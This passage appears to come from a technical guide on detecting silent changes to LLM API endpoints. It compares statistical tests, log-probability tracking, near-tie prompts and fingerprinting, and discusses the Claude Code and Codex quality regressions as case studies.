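The simplest improvement is to keep the scores and change the statistic. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between the two empirical distribution functions at every recorded score, so a moderate gap over a wide range can count for more than a large gap at one point. The Anderson–Darling test divides each squared gap by H(1 − H) before adding, where H is the share of the pooled scores at or below that point. This gives more weight to the extremes, where chance gaps are smaller.

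In the example with five response lengths from last month and five from today, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was 90/252, or 0.36. The squared gaps add up to 1.16, and 42 of the 252 arrangements give a total at least as large, so the Cramér–von Mises p-value is 42/252, or 0.17. The Anderson–Darling test gives the same p-value.

In the simulations in *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic*, which used 50 scores per sample, both tests detected a shift in the average of a bell curve nearly as often as the t-test did, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it less often. The t-test needs about a third fewer outputs than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect such a shift, so a monitor can save roughly a third of its outputs at most by switching tests. Neither test did well when only the spread changed. Kuiper's test, which adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest in the other, did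 better.

The best test depends on where the distributions differ. In *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov … Tests*, Linden (2026) compared three tests by simulating three groups, one of which differed from the others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the most power when the difference was in the middle of the distribution. The other two tests had more power when the difference was spread out and the groups had at least 2,000 observations in total. When the difference was in the tail, the Anderson–Darling test reached 62 percent power with 4,000 observations, while the power of the other two hardly exceeded their false-alarm rates. The Anderson–Darling test is therefore the best of the three for someone worried about a few extremely long answers.

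### Comparing whole texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid reducing answers to a score. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the current sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

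Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two current answers also match at 12, but a reference answer and a current answer match at only 10. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the model had not changed, the statistic would be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the two samples gives a p-value.

With this kernel, the statistic estimates the sum of (p − q)² over all tokens and positions, where p and q are the probabilities that a given token appears at a given position in the old and new models' answers. The test therefore detects changes in how often each token appears at each position, but misses changes that only affect which tokens appear together. For example, if the old model wrote "Paris" with "France" and "Rome" with "Italy" equally often, and the new model mixes the pairs at random, the test misses the change because every token's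 frequency at each position stays the same.

Gao and colleagues tested quantized and watermarked versions of five open-weight models from the Llama and Mistral families (a watermark subtly biases word choice to make the text traceable). Each sample had 250 answers of up to 50 tokens, about ten for each of 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. Median power across the alterations was 77.4 percent at the 5 percent significance level. The test had little power against a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also did worse when it compared characters instead of tokens, as it must when an API returns only text. With characters, its power against an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B was 7 percent, though it always detected a 4-bit version.

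Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After one pass through 1,000 training examples, power exceeded 50 percent, even when the examples were about code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A monitor may therefore detect an update even if its prompts cover a different subject.

The study did not include the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With 250 outputs per sample, that test's critical value is 0.12, so it would usually miss a change that moved its score by less than that. In the direct comparison in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the kernel test did better on 4-bit models but worse on hidden system prompts. That paper's own method needs a fully accessible reference model.

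In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues also compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every model and every set of prompts, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper states that no provider knew of the work before its release.

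Serving software can also alter answers, so a flag does not show that a provider quantized the model. The size of the discrepancy was only a rough guide to quality. On a set of coding problems, it explained about 39 percent of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

### Tracking log probabilities

Tests on text need so many outputs mainly because of sampling noise. Some APIs remove this problem by returning log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens.

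Suppose an update raises one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.52. A monitor that counts how often the token appears needs about 9,800 responses per sample to detect this with 80 percent power. The token's log probability rises by 0.039. If variation in the server's arithmetic gives the reported log probability a standard deviation of 0.05, a monitor that compares those values needs about 26 responses per sample.

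Chauvin and colleagues built their log-probability tracking on this idea. They send the letter "x" and request one token of output. For every token that appears in the returned lists, they average its log probability in each sample. When a list omits a token, they fill in the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two samples' averages, averaged over all the tokens, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

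The evaluation used 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, 290 in all. The alterations were fine-tuning, removing weights and adding random noise, each at several strengths. The detection score in the table is the probability that the statistic is larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection score | 95% interval | Cost per year |
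|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Kernel test | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest difference between them is cost. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Each test in the benchmark used two samples of ten responses per prompt, so at that rate a full current sample takes ten hours to collect.

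At the same prices, generating 1,000 answers a day, each 300 tokens long, would cost about $1,300 a year in output tokens. The kernel test's $146 a year would buy about 110 such answers a day, far too few for a daily Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect a small change.

Log-probability tracking was also much more sensitive. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions worked only when one in 16 was removed, and the kernel test only when one in two was. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was hard to detect with all three methods. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

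Most of the improvement comes from the data rather than the statistic, so a monitor could use one token's log probability as its score and run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on it. But only 23 percent of responding OpenRouter endpoints returned log probabilities. The method also misses changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes the model end its answers sooner.

### What the field study says about p-values

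The field study by Chauvin and colleagues covered 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, none of them confirmed. They occurred on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. At least one may have been superficial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Rates varied by provider, from nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years at Fireworks to none in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI.

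Every hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They based alarms on the test statistic instead of the p-value, requiring the statistic to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its average over the last 100 hourly comparisons.

If the statistic followed a bell curve with a known spread, a threshold of five standard deviations would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average in the study's roughly 1.7 million comparisons, while a test at the 5 percent level would have produced about 85,000. The researchers chose a much higher threshold because they had no record of the real changes and wanted to avoid false alarms on endpoints that varied a lot.

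Such caution is justified because a permutation test assumes that the 48 responses are interchangeable if the model hasn't changed, which is false if the provider moves traffic to different hardware overnight. The standard deviation is also unreliable, because the 100 hourly comparisons cover only about six days and each uses two days of responses, so they contain only a few independent comparisons. An estimate from so few can be much too small, so 12 standard deviations may be less extreme than it sounds.

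A nominal p-value of 0.001 in the field therefore means only that reshuffling the responses would rarely produce so large a difference. Ordinary changes in load or hardware can cause such a difference, so an unchanged model may produce one more often than once in 1,000 checks. The same applies to a Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value. The stricter rule also makes the test less sensitive than it was in the benchmark, so the field study probably missed many small changes.

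### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

A second method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It uses temperature zero and prompts for which the two most likely first output tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens matter, g is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature, the favoured token has probability

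p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

The table shows what happens when an update raises g by 0.01.

| Difference g, before and after | Favoured token at temperature 1 | Favoured token at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 50% to 50.25% | 50% to 99.995% |
| 1 to 1.01 | 73.1% to 73.3% | 100% to 100% |

On a tied prompt, detecting the change would take more than 600,000 outputs per sample at temperature 1, but only a handful near temperature zero. On the other prompt, lowering the temperature makes the change impossible to detect.

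The paper's theory explains this contrast. For a small change d in the difference between the logits, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one output is d² · p(1 − p)/T². On a tied prompt, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. On any other prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero.

Computers store logits with limited precision, and the rounding makes exact ties common when they would otherwise almost never occur. To find prompts that produce ties, the monitor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then records 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts, and sends each prompt three times at every check.

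The simplest alarm rule, which flags any token that appears in only one of the two samples, doesn't work with so few answers. Even if nothing has changed, an evenly tied prompt gives the same token three times in a row 25 percent of the time (2 × (1/2)³). Combining prompts solves this because, if the answers are independent, five evenly tied prompts will all give unanimous answers by chance in only about one check in 1,000. In their experiments, the researchers averaged the difference between the old and new token frequencies over the five prompts.

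On an extended benchmark with nine models, the method scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. The best version of the kernel test, run at temperature zero, scored 0.88 but cost $67. In the earlier benchmark, the kernel test scored only 0.670 and cost $146. The two benchmarks used different models and alterations, but the earlier one probably understated what a well-tuned kernel test can do.

Near-tie prompts are fairly easy to find. The researchers found at least one on 78 percent of 131 inexpensive endpoints. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes, meaning shifts that persisted for at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the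 log-probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints, so the true frequency remains uncertain.

An update usually breaks the ties, so the monitor has to find new prompts after each change. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many providers' endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, but has no firm explanation. A test at temperature zero could therefore also miss a change that affects only sampling at nonzero temperatures.

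### Fingerprints from short answers

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so there is no need to search for new ones. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests. The system converts the first token of each answer into an embedding and computes the energy distance for each prompt, which is twice the average distance between old and new embeddings, minus the average distance within the old group and the average distance within the new group. It sums these energy distances across prompts, shuffles answers within each prompt to get a p-value, and accumulates evidence over time with a sequential test.

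In trials on their own server, Leshin and colleagues' system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next hourly fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. They report no false alarms, but a server under their control has little of the variation that commercial endpoints have.

On commercial endpoints, the results varied more. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. Another alarm is of little use to users when an endpoint triggers one at nearly every check. In December, the system detected a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. That alarm was correct, although the model itself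 may not have changed.

Prompts that ask for a random choice identify a model at lower cost. Models asked to pick a number or a colour at random have strong preferences, which differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. They use a chi-square test for each question because colours have no natural order, and the result of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would depend on the order chosen for them. They then combine the five p-values so that one strong result dominates. For example, one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 give a combined value of 0.005.

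They tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models they examined in more detail, the test made the right decision more than 99.5 percent of the time, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used a similar idea to fingerprint 165 models for less than $35. With about 120 one-token queries, its error rate was 10.6 percent at the threshold where false alarms and missed mismatches were equally common.

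Telling two models apart is easier than detecting a small update to one of them. But Miao and colleagues also changed system prompts and sampling settings without changing the model, and many of these changes triggered alarms. Those are false alarms if the goal is only to check whether a reseller has swapped the model, but correct detections if the goal is to catch silent changes of any kind. The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 percent of audits under every minor change, while DeepSeek Flash failed almost all audits under moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer in lower case.

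### When the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test remains a good choice

The cheapest methods rely on a single token, often in response to a meaningless prompt, so they can miss changes later in an answer. Suppose a provider adjusts a setting that makes answers 10 percent shorter on average but leaves the first token the same. Neither log-probability tracking nor near-tie prompts would detect the change. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on answer length could detect it with enough data. If lengths follow an exponential distribution, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is 0.039, and the test needs roughly 2,500 to 4,200 answers per sample.

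That is expensive if the monitor has to pay for every answer, but a busy service already has them. A company that logs 10,000 answers a day can compute their lengths without sending extra requests. It still has to correct for changes in its traffic, and those corrections make the test less sensitive.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits a monitor that has plenty of outputs, no access to log probabilities and one continuous score that matters to users. It is most useful when any part of the distribution might change. Its result is easy to explain because the observed gap is a difference between two shares of answers, whereas a kernel discrepancy of 0.03 is harder to interpret. If only the average or the extremes matter, the t-test or the Anderson–Darling test, respectively, will usually detect a change with fewer outputs.

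I would combine the methods. Log-probability tracking, or near-tie prompts where the API doesn't provide log-probabilities, would detect small changes within hours or days for a few dollars a year. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores computed from complete answers would show whether the answers users receive have changed in length, tone or whatever else the score measures.

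## Deciding whether an alarm means the model got worse

An alarm shows that the outputs have changed, but the change may be harmless or even an improvement. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) marked Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions before and after several changes meant to make it cheaper to run. Using an 8-bit format for weights and arithmetic changed the mark on 8.7 percent of the questions but hardly moved overall accuracy. Using 8 bits for attention and for the stored record of the text so far changed the mark on 9.0 percent of the questions and measurably lowered accuracy, by 0.79 percentage points.

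A model can also get worse without any change in the monitored score, so a team should look into credible complaints even if its monitor has not raised an alarm.

### From an alarm to a diagnosis

A p-value doesn't show how large a change is, so the team should first report the observed gap with a confidence interval. Suppose two samples of 1,000 answers give a gap of 0.08. Underwood and Paillusson's inequality puts the true gap between 0.008 and 0.152 with at least 95 percent confidence, so the change could be trivial or drastic. The observed gap also tends to be too large after an alarm, because small observed gaps don't raise alarms. The critical value at this sample size is 0.061, so if the true gap is 0.03, the observed gap will be at least twice as large whenever there is an alarm.

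Next, the team finds where in the distribution the gap lies. At each score, it subtracts the share of reference scores at or below that score from the share of current scores at or below it, then looks at how the difference varies across scores.

| Current share minus reference share | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same sign everywhere, widest near the middle | Most scores moved in one direction |
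| Positive at low scores, negative at high ones | The scores became more spread out |
| Close to zero except at one end | A few outputs changed a lot |
| A sudden jump at one score | A new limit, such as a maximum answer length |

Someone can then read a few dozen answers from the affected range. Restating the gap in the score's own units also helps, because most people understand "the median answer fell from 240 words to 215" more easily than a gap of 0.08.

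The third step is to repeat the test on new outputs, with a reference sample that was not used in the test that raised the alarm. Suppose half of a monitor's alarms are false, for example because it raises one false alarm and detects one real change a year. If the repeat test has a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, it will confirm 5 percent of the false alarms and 80 percent of the real ones. The probability that a confirmed alarm is real is then 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94 percent. An unconfirmed alarm still has a 17 percent chance of being real, and a higher one if the provider may already have reversed the change.

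Repeating the test on fresh outputs can't rule out a shift in what users ask for, because those outputs will reflect the same shift. The team therefore has to check the mix of requests, reweight if necessary, and run its fixed prompt set. If the gap appears on live traffic but not on the fixed prompts, either the requests have changed or the fault depends on something the fixed prompts lack, such as a long conversation. The team should also check whether it changed something itself, such as the prompt template or the grader.

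The last step is to grade quality on matched prompts, with the old and new answers in random order so that the grader can't tell which is which. This step separates a regression from a harmless change, but it takes the most work.

### A difference large enough to matter

The usual test checks for any difference, however small. It will raise an alarm over a difference that no user would notice if there is enough data, and will miss a serious one if there is too little. To judge whether a difference matters, the team has to choose a tolerance, which is the largest loss it would accept, and compare the confidence interval with that tolerance. The tolerance works as it does in a sequential audit, but is applied to a single planned test.

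The table shows three possible results for a team that would accept a fall of up to 2 percentage points in the share of answers that pass.

| Answers in each sample | Pass rate, before and after | 95% interval for the fall, in points | Test for any difference | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80% to 79.5% | 0.1 to 0.9 | Alarm | Real but acceptable |
| 500 | 80% to 76% | −1.1 to 9.1 | No alarm | Undecided |
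| 5,000 | 80% to 75% | 3.4 to 6.6 | Alarm | Too large |

A team that relied only on the alarm would investigate the first result and ignore the second, even though the second is compatible with a fall of 9 points.

Showing that a model is good enough takes a lot of data. Even if the pass rate stayed at exactly 80 percent, a team needs about 6,300 answers per sample for an 80 percent chance that the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below 2 percentage points.

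The tolerance also depends on what users get in return. As Kübler and colleagues point out, a model that has lost some accuracy can still be useful if it runs faster or costs less.

### What direct quality testing costs

For pass/fail marks, as for refusals, the observed gap is simply the difference between the two rates. The natural test is then the two-proportion test, which compares that difference with its own sampling noise. If the true pass rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p, a 5 percent level and 80 percent power require

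n = (1.960 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent outputs in each sample. For a fall from 80 to 77 percent, n is about 2,900. With the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov critical value, which is too strict for yes-or-no scores, it is about 6,400.

Tests on the public dashboard GardenBench cost roughly 3 cents each, so 2,900 graded answers would cost about $90. That is affordable after an alarm, but doing it every day would cost about $33,000 a year. This is a good reason to monitor a cheap score daily and grade quality mainly when something looks wrong, provided the team also schedules some quality tests to catch regressions that don't show up in the cheap score.

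### Marking both versions on the same prompts

A team needs far fewer answers if it gives both versions of the model the same prompts and compares their scores prompt by prompt, because differences in difficulty between the prompts then cancel out.

Quinn McNemar's 1947 test for paired marks uses only the prompts on which the two marks differ, called flips. If neither version is better, each flip is equally likely to go either way.

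*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which two methods attempt 20 problems. They both solve the same 7 and both fail on the same 4. The new method solves 8 that the old one got wrong, and fails on 1 that the old one got right. The test uses only these 9 disagreements. Its p-value is the probability that nine fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, which is 20/512, or 0.039. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing and compares 15 successes out of 20 with 8 out of 20, gives 0.054.

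Kübler and colleagues adapt the test to detect only a decline. If b marks got worse and c got better, the p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. When the new version has done worse, this p-value is half that of the two-sided test. The team must choose the one-sided test before it sees the marks.

The sample size follows from the noise in the difference. Each prompt contributes +1 if its mark got worse, −1 if it got better and 0 if it stayed the same. If a share f of the marks flip and the pass rate falls by d, the variance per prompt is f − d², or nearly f when d is small. The number of prompts needed for 80 percent power is therefore roughly

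N = 6.18 · f/d²

for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 7.85 · f/d² for a two-sided one. The table applies this to the fall from 80 to 77 percent.

| Share of marks that flip | Prompts needed, two-sided | Prompts needed, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 340 |
| 10% | 870 | 690 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 1,370 |
| 34% | 2,950 | 2,320 |

In the last row, the two marks on a prompt are no more alike than marks on unrelated prompts, so pairing doesn't help. For a given fall in the pass rate, more flips make the fall harder to detect, because most of the extra flips cancel out and only add noise.

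How often marks flip depends on how the model generates its answers. At temperature zero, Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3 percent of marks flipped when they reran the same model with the same command, and 2.4 to 2.8 percent flipped when they changed the serving software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU. Their test raised no alarm in these four comparisons. Flips are more common with random sampling. An unchanged model that passes a prompt 90 percent of the time will get different marks on two runs of that prompt 18 percent of the time.

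A team can reduce this noise by averaging several answers to each prompt. McNemar's test doesn't apply to averages because they aren't pass/fail marks, but a permutation test, which shuffles the old and new marks within each prompt, still gives a valid p-value. Kübler and colleagues recommend this kind of test for any mark with more than two values, because reducing such marks to pass or fail loses information.

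Pairing made a large difference in the paper's experiments. For the 8-bit version that lost 0.79 points, the paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002, whereas an ordinary two-proportion test on the same pass rates would give about 0.07. The paper also reports detecting a fall of 0.3 points in a larger model, but that evidence is weaker. The p-value was 0.025, and the researchers counted a result as significant if any of three related tests gave a p-value below 0.05, which could allow a false-alarm rate of up to 15 percent. By the formula above, detecting a fall that small with 80 percent power would take about 29,000 prompts.

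Prompts that never flip between pass and fail cost money and add no information, so Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping them. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions at a low temperature, and it got the same result, pass or fail, every time on nearly half of them. The remaining questions accounted for 86 percent of the flips caused by one kind of quantization and 89 percent of those caused by another.

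Trimming the set this far is risky when the cause of a silent change is unknown. It leaves only questions on which the old model was uncertain, but a bug might break tasks that the old model always got right. Keeping a random sample of the easy prompts is safer.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, which the company had reversed or fixed by 20 April.

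On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, so it wasn't strictly silent. Users said they would rather have the better answers, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

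On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This was meant to happen once, when the user came back, but a bug made it happen again at every later turn. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

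On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make the model less wordy, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) describes this as a 3 percent drop in quality, but the result came from a single evaluation, which Anthropic didn't name.

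The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The bug was especially hard to find because two unrelated experiments obscured it, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions.

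This table's answers about whether a daily test would have raised an alarm are inferences, because Anthropic hasn't published results from any such test. They assume that the monitor runs tasks through Claude Code. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so a monitor that sent its prompts there would not have detected them.

| Change | In effect | Daily test on answer length | Daily test on quality |
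|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Unlikely for visible text, likely for total tokens | Possible after weeks of pooling |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Unlikely | Only if it included resumed sessions |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Likely within a day | Uncertain even after four days |

Less reasoning should reduce the total number of tokens and the waiting time, even if the text that users see doesn't get shorter, so a test on either of those measures would probably have raised an alarm quickly. Quality is harder to judge. If the pass rate fell by 2 points and 10 percent of marks flipped between pass and fail, detecting the fall would take about 1,550 paired prompts, or about 16 days for a monitor that graded 100 new prompts a day.

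A fixed prompt set that starts a new session for every prompt could not have revealed the bug, because no session would sit idle for an hour. Live traffic would have included affected sessions, but normal sessions would have diluted the difference. If 5 percent of outputs came from affected sessions and their scores had a gap of 0.2 from normal scores, the overall gap would be 0.01, and detecting it would take 37,000 to 63,000 outputs per sample. Testing only resumed sessions would take 92 to 158 per sample.

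The share of text reused from a cache in resumed sessions might have been a better score to track. Each deletion also forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have reused, so this share would probably have fallen sharply. Anthropic believes the reprocessing is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The length limit would have been the easiest change to detect and the easiest to dismiss. Suppose 30 percent of final responses used to exceed 100 words and the limit halved this share. The gap at 100 words would be 0.15, which the test could detect with fewer than 300 responses per sample. But Anthropic wanted shorter responses, so an alarm on length would have looked like proof that the new line was working, while the loss in coding quality went unnoticed.

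Even the length test would have been hard to interpret for Opus 4.7. Anthropic released the model on the same day as the limit, so Claude Code had no earlier responses from it to use as a reference. Opus 4.7 also tends to write more than Opus 4.6, so comparing their response lengths would have combined that difference with the effect of the instruction to be brief, and the two could have partly cancelled out.

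A quality test might not have raised an alarm in time. If the drop was 3 points and 10 percent of marks flipped, a one-sided paired test on 100 prompts would detect it only about 24 percent of the time. Pooling the prompts from all four days would raise this to about 60 percent. Both estimates assume that the prompts resembled the one evaluation that showed the drop, which Anthropic's original evaluations apparently did not.

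Before a planned change, a team can write down which scores it expects to change and by how much, then test separately for a loss of quality. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases, which would allow time to compare the new version with a concurrent control. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

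### Complaints without one large cause

By contrast, an investigation at OpenAI six months earlier found no single large problem that could explain a lasting decline in Codex, the company's coding agent (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Users had reported a decline since the launch of its new model in September 2025, although the company's main product metrics showed no immediate sign of one.

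To make the faults easier to locate, the team first linked each user report to the hardware that had handled the request, moved all OpenAI staff to the public setup and removed more than 60 software switches that could make one user's version differ from another's. It then tested possible causes one at a time. It evaluated the model on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines and took those machines out of service. It ruled out recent prompt changes, web search and two extra line breaks in the requests sent to the model.

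One real bug, which made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. If it affected the same share of outputs, the true gap on any score would be at most 0.0025, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need at least 590,000 outputs per sample to detect it. If the bug's rate was close to 0.25 percent, searching about 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for answers that switch languages would have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

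Part of the decline may have come from how people used the product. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that the model did worse the more often this happened within a session. A growing share of sessions used these summaries, and users were also connecting more external tools. A monitor on live traffic could have recorded a real fall in quality even if the model had stayed the same. In that case, a fixed set of short prompts would have shown no fall, and comparing the two results would have suggested investigating long sessions.

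In September 2026, complaints about another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, led to the discovery of specific faults. According to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), Tibo announced that some misconfigured servers had measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic. An optional experiment, which affected an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 users, could also make the model stop too early or reply to old messages. Comparing scores between servers, or between users inside and outside the experiment, would have been more sensitive to these faults than comparing all of one day's traffic with another's.
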